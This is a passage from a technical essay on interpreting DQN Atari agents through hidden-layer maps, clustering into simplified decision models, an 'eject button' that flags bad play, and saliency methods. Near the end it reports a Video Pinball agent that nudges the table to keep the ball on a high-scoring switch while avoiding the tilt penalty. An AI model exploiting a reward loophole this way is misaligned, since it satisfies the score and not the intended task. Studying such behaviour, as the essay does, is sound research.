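where h(s) is the representation of state *s* (the activations of the last hidden layer), w_a is the list of weights for action *a*, and b_a is the bias. The dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a toy network has two hidden units and no biases, and its weights for "left" are (1, 3). The representation (2, 1) gives "left" a Q-value of 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The representation (5, 0) also gives 5, so the Q-value of "left" can't distinguish the two states, but the Q-values of other actions may. If the weights for "right" are (2, 1), then "right" is worth 5 in the first state and 10 in the second, so the agent has no preference in the first state and prefers "right" in the second.

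Even all the Q-values together don't determine the activations of the last hidden layer. In the full network, the linear output layer computes at most 18 Q-values from 512 activations. The activations can therefore change in at least 512 − 18 = 494 independent directions without altering any Q-value, provided that no activation has to fall below zero. If a fact about the game affects the activations only along these directions, the last hidden layer encodes it but the output doesn't use it. So finding the number of remaining lives in that layer doesn't by itself show that the number affects play.

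Distances between representations are ambiguous as well, because they can change while the network's outputs stay the same. A hidden unit computes max(0, *z*), where *z* is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias. Multiplying all its incoming weights and its bias by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, because max(0, 10*z*) = 10 max(0, *z*). Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then exactly cancels the effect on the next layer, so every Q-value and the policy stay the same.

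Here is the effect of doing this to the second unit of the toy network, whose weights for "left" change from (1, 3) to (1, 0.3):

| State | Representation before | Representation after | Value of "left", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 10) | 5 |
| B | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| C | (2, 3) | (2, 30) | 11 |

Before the change, A is 2 away from C and about 3.2 away from B, so C is its nearest neighbour. Afterwards, A is 20 away from C and about 10.4 away from B, so B is nearest. The two networks play identically, but a researcher who grouped states by distance would get different groups from each. This matters for t-SNE, which maps the hidden layer by keeping near neighbours together.

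Such maps can still be useful despite this argument. Training may not produce units with such uneven scales, and a researcher can divide each unit's activations by their typical size before measuring distances. But that is still the researcher's choice, and the network's behaviour doesn't determine whether it is right. It is safer to look at the product of an activation and its outgoing weight, because the change doesn't affect it. In state A, for example, the second unit adds 3 to the value of "left" both before and after the change.

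The order of the units in a hidden layer is also arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output, so unit 137 in one trained network need not correspond to unit 137 in another.

### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

DQN allows complete access, so one might hope to overcome these difficulties with enough data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested a similar hope about the brain by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The Atari 2600, whose games DQN plays, contains a virtually identical processor.

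Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed 3,510 of its transistors, with all their connections. From this they built a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they observed little more than the games starting up.

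In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. When disabled, 1,560 of the transistors each stopped all three games, 1,565 made no difference, and 186 stopped only one game. These 186 belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, so Jonas and Kording knew it would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

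They also found a few transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. They note that none of the five they present is directly involved in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arises because switching rate and brightness both vary between stages of the game.

Next, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 signals they knew existed in the chip. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, so the method had found real variables. But the results still revealed little about how the chip computes. They were a long way from the description a student of electrical engineering would learn, in which a processor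 fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

If a researcher deletes one of DQN's hidden units and the score drops, the agent needed that unit, but the unit's function remains unknown. If a unit's activation rises with the ball's height, the unit may be responding to something else that usually changes with the height.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that starting a game exercises only some of the chip's functions, and that their compression method could detect only linear relationships. They think the lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running. Better theory would also have helped, since anyone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) emphasizes this last point and identifies a structural theory of function as what was missing.

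Others have questioned what the result implies. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* cites it and asks whether examining the processor is the best way to learn what governs behaviour. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that a chip has a hierarchy of modules, whereas nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised that way. Nobody knows whether DQN's last hidden layer can be either, as no engineer divided it into modules. It may contain no equivalent of a chip's adder for researchers to find.

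*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) raises a general problem with known-answer tests. If researchers test their methods on systems with neat, familiar mechanisms, they may select methods that find only such mechanisms. It would be more impressive if a method revealed a mechanism nobody had thought of and later experiments confirmed it.

DQN is also easier to study than the chip in some ways. It has no memory beyond its four input pictures, and it computes its Q-values in one pass through five layers. Researchers can calculate how a tiny change in any pixel or weight would affect the output, which is impossible with the chip's on-off logic. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the console in software to make such calculations possible there too. They did this because nobody independently knows how a deep network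 really works, so an explanation can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". That seems slightly too pessimistic. If someone claims that a unit tracks oxygen, researchers can change the oxygen level and see whether the unit's activation changes with it. Such experiments can refute many bad explanations, but they can't easily show that a good one is complete.

### Reasons to open the box

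The most practical motive is debugging. Gradient descent finds the weights, but people have to choose the network design, the discount factor, the number of input frames and much else. Zahavy and colleagues observe that most practitioners make these choices by trial and error or by exhaustive search. Trying three values for each of five settings takes 3⁵ = 243 training runs, and in 2015 each run of DQN involved about 38 days' worth of play. The low score from a bad run gives a researcher little idea of what to change, but discovering that the agent treats divers as enemies would suggest where to start.

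Researchers also have a scientific motive. Zahavy and colleagues wanted to explain DQN's success through the representations it had learned, and hoped the explanation would help people design better algorithms.

Some people wonder whether a machine's concepts resemble ours. In an online discussion of Mnih and colleagues' 2015 map of Space Invaders states, one reader doubted that the agent had concepts such as a ship, a shield or a group of invaders. The reader argued that human players would quickly adapt if the ship fired from the top of the screen to the bottom. Another replied that the agent's concepts are bound to be alien, because its world consists only of coordinates and patterns of movement. A more specific suggestion was that one could probably match the network's representations to the player's position, the height of the enemies and the aim of a shot.

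These guesses are useful because researchers can test them, either by altering the game to see whether the agent adapts or by training a small model to predict the player's position from the activations. The two tests can give different results, since a network could encode the ship's position accurately and still fail completely when the ship moves to the top of the screen.

DQN's design doesn't include an internal simulator of the game, though the same discussion included a claim that it has one. Mnih and colleagues call the algorithm "model-free", meaning it learns Q-values without explicitly building a model of how the emulator behaves. The hidden layers may still contain information about what is likely to happen next, since predicting future reward often depends on it.

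The reason with the highest stakes is to learn whether people can trust an agent. Zahavy and colleagues note the growing interest in using deep reinforcement learning for driving and medicine, and argue that people need to know more about what an agent is learning before they rely on it there. An agent can score well in testing because of a regularity that doesn't hold elsewhere, and people can't detect this from the score.

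Cynthia Rudin argues against gaining confidence this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She says that where mistakes can seriously harm people, they should use models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation of a black box can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and criminal record.

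Her argument is strongest against simple imitations of a network, such as decision trees trained to copy its choices. It is weaker against narrower claims, such as "switching off this unit never changed the action on these 10,000 screens", which can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the network. Even if there are good alternatives to DQN, someone who wants to know how DQN works still has to study it.

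It is less clear whether an interpretable model could replace DQN. Atari screens consist of raw pixels rather than meaningful features, but hand-designed features later came close to DQN's performance in several games, which supports Rudin more than one might expect. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defend the study of networks after training. They argue that models with built-in interpretability are often too rigid for complex tasks and lose performance, while methods applied after training work on existing networks without changing their design. They are arguing for a research programme and offer no new experiment to support it. They also accept much of the criticism, writing that these methods can create illusions of understanding and often produce measurements with little predictive power.

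## Maps and clusters of the last hidden layer

The earliest way of studying DQN's representations was to map them. Each game state produces 512 activations in the last hidden layer, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space. If an algorithm places these points on a plane and keeps similar ones together, a researcher can pick out groups of states and see what their screens have in common. Mnih and colleagues did this in 2015 with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton had introduced in 2008.

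### How t-SNE draws a map

The algorithm starts by turning the distances between representations into probabilities. For a state *i*, every other state *j* gets the share

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between the two representations, the sum runs over all states except *i*, and σ_i is a width that sets how far the neighbourhood of *i* extends. If there are only three other states, at distances 1, 2 and 5, and the width is 1, their shares are 82%, 18% and about five in a million. Moving the third state to distance 50 would barely change these shares, since its own is already practically zero.

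t-SNE picks a separate width for each state. The user sets a number called the perplexity, often between 5 and 50, which is roughly how many neighbours each state should have. The algorithm then adjusts the width until the shares spread over about that many. Finally, it averages the shares in the two directions to get a single probability p_ij for each pair.

Next it scatters the points on the plane, usually at random, and works out a second set of probabilities from their positions:

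q_ij = (1 + D_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ_kl (1 + D_kl²)⁻¹

where D_ij is the distance on the map and the sum runs over all pairs. This formula comes from Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails, meaning that it falls off slowly with distance. With a width of 1, the top line of the first formula drops to 0.01 at a distance of about 3. The top line of the second doesn't drop that far until a distance of about 10. A plane has much less room around each point than a space of 512 dimensions, and without the heavy tails, moderately distant states would crowd together in the middle of the map.

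The algorithm then moves the points little by little to bring the two sets of probabilities into agreement. It measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

C is zero when the two sets are identical, but it penalises some errors more than others. With only two pairs of states, for example, if one pair has 99% of the probability in the original space and each has 50% in the map, the map shows two distant states as close together as two neighbours, and C is 0.64. If each pair has 50% in the original space but one has only 1% in the map, the map has separated two neighbours, and C is 1.61. Minimising C therefore does more to keep neighbours together than to keep distant states apart.

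A researcher can put some trust in near neighbours on the map, ideally after checking that they are also close in the original space. The size of a cluster means very little. If one state has neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 5 and another has them at 10, 20 and 50, t-SNE gives the second a width ten times as large and the shares come out the same, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally big. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because the probabilities barely distinguish far from very far and the heavy tails stretch moderate distances. Another random start can put the clusters in different places, and with a low perplexity even random points can form clumps that look like real groups. The rescaling problem adds to these difficulties because it affects the distances before t-SNE starts.

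### Two maps of Space Invaders

For their first map, Mnih and colleagues recorded the last hidden layer during two hours of the agent's play and coloured each point by its state value. Screens that look alike were mostly close together. Full screens of invaders and nearly cleared ones both had high values, because clearing a screen brings a new full one. Half-cleared screens had lower values.

Mnih and colleagues also found some neighbours on the map that looked quite different but had similar expected rewards. In their examples, the screens differ in the shields that protect the player's ship, which matter little near the end of a level. This suggests that the network has learned to discount a visible difference that hardly affects the score. However, they picked out these screens as examples and didn't report how common such neighbours are or how far apart they lie in the original 512 dimensions.

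The patches of similar colour are less informative than they look, because they follow partly from the algebra of the output layer. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the activations, so the state values V of two states *s* and *s′* obey

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ W × (distance between h(s) and h(s′))

where W is the length of the longest of the weight lists w_a. If W is 0.5, two states whose values differ by 2 must be at least 4 apart. Very close neighbours therefore have similar values in any network of this design, including an untrained one whose values mean nothing. The reverse doesn't hold, since states with equal values can be far apart. On the Space Invaders map, the full screens and the nearly cleared ones are in different places despite their similar values, so value alone doesn't decide where a state goes.

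For the second map, Mnih and colleagues added 30 minutes of human play. The points from human play and agent play formed similar structures, with overlapping clusters. To the researchers, this suggested that the representations generalise to states that other policies produce, and that the agent follows sequences of states similar to those in human play.

The overlap shows that the network represents many states from human play much like states from its own. But both players face the same invaders in the same formation, so even an untrained network would probably place many of their screens together. The claim about sequences goes further than the map supports, because the map shows individual states without their order. It would have been more convincing to let the agent take over from states the human had reached and check whether it scored as much as the network predicted.

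### Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman

Zahavy and colleagues developed a method for working out what an agent does from such maps. They recorded the 512 activations for each of 120,000 states, which makes about 7.2 billion pairs of states. To keep the computation manageable, they used principal component analysis to reduce each state's activations to 50 weighted sums, then ran a faster approximation of t-SNE. The 50 sums capture the largest variations in the activations, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to the Q-values.

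Zahavy and colleagues also wrote programs to extract features from the emulator's frames, such as the player's position or the number of lives, and coloured the points by each feature. They could click on a point to see its screen, then step forwards or backwards through the game. On a three-dimensional version of the map, arrows marked the moves from each state to the next. They found the hand-made features very useful but laborious to produce. The colouring is also limited to features that someone thought to extract.

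In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left side of the wall. The ball was heading for the tunnel in one cluster, on the right in another, and bouncing back after hitting bricks in the third. Once the agent entered this group, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished, and the state value rose during that time. All the arrows out of the group passed through a single point on the map. After that, the agent moved among clusters that differed mainly in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Zahavy and colleagues call the digging an option, the field's term for a routine that runs over many time-steps and has its own rules for starting and stopping.

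Another cluster came from a bug in the emulator that sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is complete. The network gave these states values as high as those of the other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the representation reflects the game's dynamics and not only its pixels. The high values suggest that the network predicts many points when the ball is above the wall, however it got there. The separate cluster is weaker evidence for their conclusion, because a ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks different from a ball above a finished one.

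The map also helped find faults. When Zahavy and colleagues coloured the points by time, they noticed that the agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left. The ball was bouncing in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks, and the agent didn't break it out of that pattern.

The Seaquest map separated states mainly by oxygen level and by whether a diver was aboard. With a diver aboard, the agent kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low, then surfaced to refuel. This routine began at one of two places on the map, depending on how much oxygen the agent had when it picked up the diver, but always ended in the same place. A second refuelling cluster contained states in which the agent had surfaced too early, with plenty of oxygen left. Without a diver, the agent rose almost to the surface as its oxygen fell and kept shooting there, having learned not to surface completely.

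In Seaquest, the state values varied with the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. They didn't rise when a diver was on the screen or aboard, or when the agent was close to refuelling. The agent never visited the bottom third of the screen and never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that it hadn't learned what divers are for, and their saliency maps seem to support this. The low values alone could also be read as accurate for the way the agent played, since it never surfaced with six divers and a diver therefore brought it no closer to the bonus. They are still poor estimates of what good play could achieve.

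In Pacman, the player eats small bricks in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. The clusters separated states by how many bricks remained, and states in the same cluster shared a brick pattern and a player location. Four bonus bricks in the corners make the ghosts harmless for a while, and the agent collected them at regular times and in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. In one cluster, the agent hid from the ghosts in the top left corner. Zahavy and colleagues describe the policy as location-based, much like a solution to a maze.

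A bonus box sometimes appears in Pacman and is worth 100 points, while an ordinary brick is worth 1. States in which the box was visible had low values, which Zahavy and colleagues attribute to reward clipping. Clipping explains why the box didn't raise the values, but not why they were lower than elsewhere.

The first states of each game also had their own places on the maps. At the start there are no earlier frames, so the program fills the rest of the input stack with blank pictures. The network gave these states wrong values, probably because only the first three inputs of an episode contain blank pictures, so it rarely trains on them. Zahavy and colleagues suggest filling the stack with copies of the first frame instead. Terminal states, where the training target contains no future reward, all fell into one region of the map, as they should.

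### A simplified model of the game

Reading a map by eye is laborious and leaves room for wishful thinking, so Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor tried to automate it in *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016). They clustered the points on a t-SNE map and estimated how likely the agent was to move from each cluster to every other. They tried this on two Atari games and called it work in progress because they still lacked numerical results for most of their criteria. The extended version of *Graying the black box*, which Zahavy and Mannor wrote with Nir Baram, develops the idea into the Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP).

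A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem. It lists the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A full list for an Atari game would be far too long to read. The SAMDP shortens it by treating each cluster of states as one state and each stretch of play between two clusters as one action, called a skill.

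Zahavy and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that crosses a maze to a ball and comes back. Clusters based on position alone mix the outward and return journeys, because the two routes overlap. The researchers therefore mirrored the return journey onto a second copy of the maze. If the maze is 10 squares wide, an agent at column 3 stays at 3 on the way out but moves to 2 × 10 − 3 = 17 on the way back. Clustering the new coordinates then separates the two journeys. The researchers designed these coordinates by hand, and they hope that DQN's hidden layer provides equally good ones without help.

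The clusters come from a time-aware version of k-means. Ordinary k-means assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. The time-aware version compares each centre with a window of 2w + 1 successive states instead of a single state. For example, three successive states might lie at 1, 6 and 2 on a line, with centres at 0 and 10. Ordinary k-means assigns the middle state to the centre at 10, because it is 4 away from that centre and 6 away from the other. With a window of three, the squared distances add up to 1 + 36 + 4 = 41 for the centre at 0 and 81 + 16 + 64 = 161 for the centre at 10, so the middle state is assigned to the centre at 0, which is also the nearest centre to the states before and after it.

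For the Atari games, Zahavy and colleagues applied this algorithm to three numbers per state: its two t-SNE coordinates and its value, all rescaled to have the same spread. They also tried using the activations without t-SNE, but preferred this version because it was fast and gave "nice results". The algorithm therefore uses distances on the map, including the gaps between groups, which t-SNE does not preserve. Value is also one of the three inputs, so states in the same cluster can be expected to have similar values.

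The rest is counting. If the agent leaves cluster *i* for cluster *j* in 70% of cases, then P_ij is 0.7. The length k_ij of that skill is the average number of time-steps it took, and its reward r_ij is the average discounted reward along the way. The value of being in cluster *i* is then

v_i = Σ_j P_ij (r_ij + γ^k_ij v_j)

This is the Bellman equation again, except that each step now lasts k_ij time-steps and the agent follows its usual policy instead of the best one. Writing *r* for the list of average rewards and γᵏP for the table of discounted probabilities, one gets v = r + γᵏP v. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γᵏP) v = r, and therefore

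v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Zahavy and colleagues print a plus sign in place of the minus, which must be a slip, because future rewards would then count against a state. Imagine two clusters that the agent alternates between, earning 1 each time, with skills of about ten time-steps, so that γᵏ is about 0.9. The correct value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but the printed formula gives 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53.

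The model depends on the number of clusters *K*, the window setting *w*, and the random start. Zahavy and colleagues tried *K* from 15 to 25 and *w* from 1 to 7, and compared the resulting models on four criteria, for all of which lower values are better.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Value error | How far the model's values are from DQN's own, as a share of the latter |
| Inertia | How widely the states are spread within each cluster |
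| Intensity factor | How often the agent leaves a cluster, relative to how often it stays |
| Entropy | How unpredictable the next cluster is |

A cluster adds nothing to the entropy if the agent always moves from it to the same next cluster, and log 2 (about 0.69) per state if the agent is equally likely to move to either of two. To combine the four criteria, they ranked the models on each and chose the one whose worst rank was the least bad, which they found by going down the four lists together until one model had appeared on all of them.

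For Breakout, the automatic clusters largely matched those the researchers had identified by hand, and the agent usually moved from a given cluster to only a few others. The match suggests that the algorithm works, but it doesn't independently confirm the clusters, because both sets come from the same kind of t-SNE map.

### Testing the model

Zahavy and colleagues compared the chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none of them scored better. This rules out very little, because the random models were bound to do badly on the intensity factor, the entropy and the inertia. Random assignment to 20 clusters gives each state a 95% chance of being in a different cluster from the state before it, so these models contain hardly any lasting skills. Clusters of raw pixels would probably have beaten them too, and would have been a much better comparison.

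The model's value estimates were very close to DQN's, but this only checks that the two sets of estimates are consistent, since neither is the actual return. A test using game scores was more informative. For each cluster, the researchers identified the skill the model rated highest, then checked whether the agent chose it more often in high-scoring games. In most clusters, it did. They also built the model from one part of the data and tested it on the rest, where its preferred moves resembled those of the best games more than those of the worst.

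The most practical test was an "eject button", which hands control to a person when the agent is about to play badly. Zahavy and colleagues used 100 recorded games to build the model and 60 to test it. They estimated two sets of probabilities for moving between clusters, one from the best of the 100 games and one from the worst. In each test game, they ejected the agent as soon as its moves between clusters fitted the worst games better than the best. The average score of the games without an ejection was higher than the average of all 60 by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman.

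These figures show that the model could pick out weaker games from the agent's path through the clusters. Zahavy and colleagues call the figures performance gains, but nobody took over after an ejection, and no game went better than before. If 20 of 60 games average 100 points and the other 40 average 250, the overall average is 200, and leaving out the 20 weaker games raises it by 25%.

The button's usefulness depends on how many games it stops, which they don't report, though the gains imply a minimum. Breakout scores can't be negative, so the games it didn't stop can't have earned more in total than all 60 did. If their average was 1.36 times the overall average, there were at most 60/1.36, or 44, and the button must have stopped at least 16. By the same reasoning, it stopped at least 10 games in Seaquest and 3 in Pacman. A simpler alarm, such as one that goes off when the state value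 drops below a threshold, might have done as well and would have been easy to compare.

### Does DQN learn an internal model?

Zahavy and colleagues draw different conclusions from much the same maps in the two versions of *Graying the black box*. In the first, they attribute DQN's success to its ability to learn hierarchies in space and time. In the second, their main observation is that DQN learns "an internal model" of the game without being trained to.

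An internal model in the usual sense would let the network predict what happens next if the agent takes a certain action. The SAMDP contains such information, but the researchers supplied it by counting the moves between clusters in recordings of the emulator. The network's activations only determined which cluster each state belonged to. One could get a similar diagram by clustering the states by their raw pixels and counting the moves in the same way, so the diagram doesn't show that the network learned a model of Breakout.

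For support, Zahavy and colleagues cite work in control theory on when a controller must contain a model of the signals it has to deal with. That work concerns controllers with an internal state that changes over time, which DQN lacks, so it isn't obvious that the result applies. The hidden layer may still encode facts that help predict the game's next state. To find out, researchers would have to test whether they can predict that state better from the activations and the action than from the pixels.

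The clusters could also simply group similar pictures, which a network can do without any training. Consider a unit whose incoming weights are each +1 or −1 at random. Its weighted sums for two screens differ by Σ w_k Δ_k, where Δ_k is the difference in pixel *k*. If we square this and average over all possible random weights, the cross terms cancel and leave Σ Δ_k², the squared distance between the two screens. A layer with many such units therefore roughly preserves distances between pictures. The rectifiers distort the distances, but similar inputs still tend to give similar outputs, even after several layers.

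The similarity of consecutive screens makes this worse. The agent makes about 15 decisions a second, so if the recording includes every one, 120,000 states cover a little over two hours of play. The screens most similar to a given one are often those just before and after it. With a perplexity of 30, a state's whole neighbourhood on the map could consist of the second before it and the second after it. Anything that changes slowly, such as the oxygen level, the number of bricks or the presence of a diver, would then show up as neat patches of colour on the map, regardless of what the network had learned.

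Some of the clusters look like groups of similar pictures. In Seaquest, the states after the submarine is destroyed form three clusters, depending on whether it appears in black and white, as drops or not at all, although the player can do nothing useful in any of them. Two of the low-oxygen clusters differ from others by a flicker in the oxygen bar. In Pacman, the pattern of bricks and the player's location are visible on the screen. Because the layouts in these games are fixed, states that mean the same thing nearly always look the same too. A game that generates a new layout for every episode would make it much easier to tell whether clusters reflect meaning or appearance.

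In Seaquest, states with a collected diver have their own region on the map, which is harder to explain by similar pixels or values. Only a few pixels show the collected diver, so a comparison of raw pixels would give them less weight than a passing shark. Similar values can't explain the grouping either, because having a diver aboard doesn't raise the state value. The grouping fits the idea that training made the network sensitive to this small detail because of its consequences for surfacing. The slow-change explanation still applies, however, since a diver stays aboard for many seconds at a time.

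Neither version of *Graying the black box* includes a map of raw pixels or of an untrained network, and Mnih and colleagues' maps of Space Invaders lack these comparisons too. Both would be easy to make from the same recordings. Researchers could do better still by measuring neighbours directly, without a map. For each Seaquest state, they could find the ten nearest states from other episodes, which removes the effect of time, and count how many match it on whether a diver is aboard. If the match rate were 95% for the trained network and 60% for both the pixels and an untrained network, training would clearly have made the difference. If all three gave 95%, the clusters would not be evidence of learning.

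A stricter test would compare the distances between states with how differently the states behave. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same expected reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to bisimilar states. States can have equal values without being bisimilar. With γ at 0.99, for example, a state whose only reward is 0.99 now has the same value as one whose only reward is 1 a step later. A network that grouped states only by value would put these two together, whereas one that represented the game's dynamics would keep them apart.

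The claim about hierarchy partly reflects the games' rules. Destroyed bricks in Breakout don't come back until the screen changes or the game restarts, so any agent that digs a tunnel passes from states without one to states with one and can't return before then. The agent's choice of the left side and its persistence there come from its policy. But DQN picks each action separately and has no component that decides to dig a tunnel and then delegates the details. The people who looked at the map supplied the two-level description.

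The clusters also don't explain why DQN plays well. Zahavy and colleagues chose Pacman because DQN is very good at it and Seaquest because it is not, yet they found clusters and routines in both. In the first version of their paper, they proposed training a classifier to recognise the clusters and then learning a separate control rule for each. They meant this as a way to design better algorithms, but it would also be a good test of the hierarchy. If a very simple rule within each cluster matched DQN's score, and the same rules did much worse with clusters drawn from raw pixels, this would show that the hidden layer divides the game into parts that matter for playing it.

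## Saliency maps: which pixels affect the output

Clustering can show that DQN separates Seaquest screens with a diver aboard from those without one, but not which pixels the network uses to separate them. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects an output of the network, usually as a heat map laid over the game screen. Researchers can compute one for a trained network from gradients, by altering parts of the screen, or by passing a score backwards through the layers. They can also build a module into the network that produces a map during play.

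### How to compute a saliency map

The gradient method measures how much a Q-value would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

S(i) = |∂Q(s, a) / ∂x_i|

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel *i*. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the output with respect to each of the 28,224 inputs in one backward pass. Training uses the same procedure to find the effect of each weight, but here the weights stay fixed.

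Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes in a pixel, but objects in Atari games move or vanish, which can change pixels by a lot. Suppose a tiny network has one pixel and computes Q = max(0, 2x − 1). At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is 2, so an increase of 0.01 raises Q by 0.02. Erasing the pixel lowers Q by 0.6, not by the 1.6 obtained by multiplying the gradient by the brightness. At a brightness of 0.4 the gradient is zero, although brightening the pixel to 0.8 would raise Q by 0.6. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, also object that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, which makes the maps hard to read.

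Their alternative is to blur a small region and measure how the output changes. If I is the screen, A a blurred copy of it and M a mask that is highest at the chosen point and fades with distance, the altered screen is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A ball pixel with brightness 1, a blurred value of 0.2 and a mask value of 0.5 ends up at 0.6. The saliency of the chosen point is

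S = ½ ‖f(I) − f(I′)‖²

where *f* is the list of outputs under study, and the double bars with the square mean that one squares the change in each output and adds up the results. If blurring the ball lowers a state value from 4 to 3.4, the saliency is 0.18. If it lowers the value to 2.8, the saliency is 0.72, so a drop twice as large looks four times as strong. Squaring also hides whether the value went up or down.

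Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 screen, which takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent. Older versions covered each region with a grey square, which can look like a new object. Blurring avoids this, but it changes nothing in a uniform area, so the middle of a large empty space gets a saliency of zero even if the absence of an enemy there matters.

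Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the Q-value itself and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In its basic form, the relevance of unit *i* is

R_i = Σ_j ( x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj ) R_j

where x_i is the unit's activation, w_ij its weight to unit *j* in the next layer, and R_j the relevance that unit *j* has already received. Take the toy network from earlier, with activations (2, 1) and weights (1, 3) for "left". The Q-value of 5 splits into 2 for the first hidden unit and 3 for the second. Now suppose the second unit got its activation of 1 from two inputs, both equal to 2, with weights 1.5 and −1. They contributed 3 and −2, so they receive 3 × 3/1 = 9 and 3 × (−2)/1 = −6, which still add up to 3.

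The example also shows a weakness, which is that relevance values grow large when contributions nearly cancel. Practical versions therefore add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately, and these choices change the resulting map. In a network of rectifiers without biases, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel's gradient by its brightness. For the first input above, the gradient is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and multiplying it by the input's value of 2 again gives 9. A completely black pixel has zero brightness, so it always gets zero relevance under this rule.

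### The choice of output

A DQN outputs one value per action, and a saliency map can change completely depending on whether it measures one of those values or a difference between them. Suppose the value of "left" is 5 and the value of "right" is 3, so the agent goes left. If covering part of the screen lowers both values by 1, a map for "left" highlights that part even though the agent still goes left. If covering another part raises "right" to 6 and leaves "left" at 5, the agent goes right, but the same map does not highlight that part.

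The dueling network makes it easier to separate these effects because it computes state value and advantages in two different streams. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) computed gradient maps for each stream in the racing game Enduro. The value stream was sensitive to the score and to the road, especially near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream was not very sensitive to the input until a car was directly ahead. This makes sense, since steering matters most when a crash is close, but the evidence is only a few example frames.

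### Divers, digits and pinball

Zahavy and colleagues used gradient maps on DQN itself to support their conclusion that the Seaquest agent hadn't learned what divers are for. They show three screens with a diver available. The gradient is strong on a diver that the agent is shooting at in the first, strong on both a diver and an enemy in the second, and not strong on the diver in the third. They conclude that the agent sometimes treats divers as enemies.

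Three pictures are weak evidence for that conclusion. The maps show which pixels affect the predicted value, so they can't explain why the agent fired. A more direct test would be to replace the diver with an enemy in the same position and compare the Q-values for firing.

Zahavy and colleagues also found that in several games the gradients were strong on the digits of the score, so DQN's value estimates depended partly on the displayed score. They suspect that this hurts the agent in Breakout. Clearing the first wall of bricks earns 448 points and brings up an identical second wall, so only the displayed score has changed. The best agents at the time reached about 450 points out of a possible 896, so they stopped scoring almost as soon as the second wall appeared.

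The score is a useful shortcut during training because it indicates how much of the wall is left, but the maps don't show that the digits cause the failure. An agent that rarely clears the first wall has little experience of what follows, which could explain the failure regardless of the digits. Zahavy and colleagues suggest training an agent without the score pixels, which would test their explanation. Another test would be to show a trained agent the second wall with the digits from the start of the game and see whether it plays better.

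Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied relevance propagation to Atari agents in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. In Breakout, the heat maps showed relevance concentrating on the ball and the paddle as training progressed, and later on the tunnel. In Video Pinball, their agent hardly needed the flippers. It got the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over the switch, gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. A viewer could discover this trick from a recording of the game, but the heat maps also show which objects contribute to the agent's predictions.

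### Blurred screens and a planted hint

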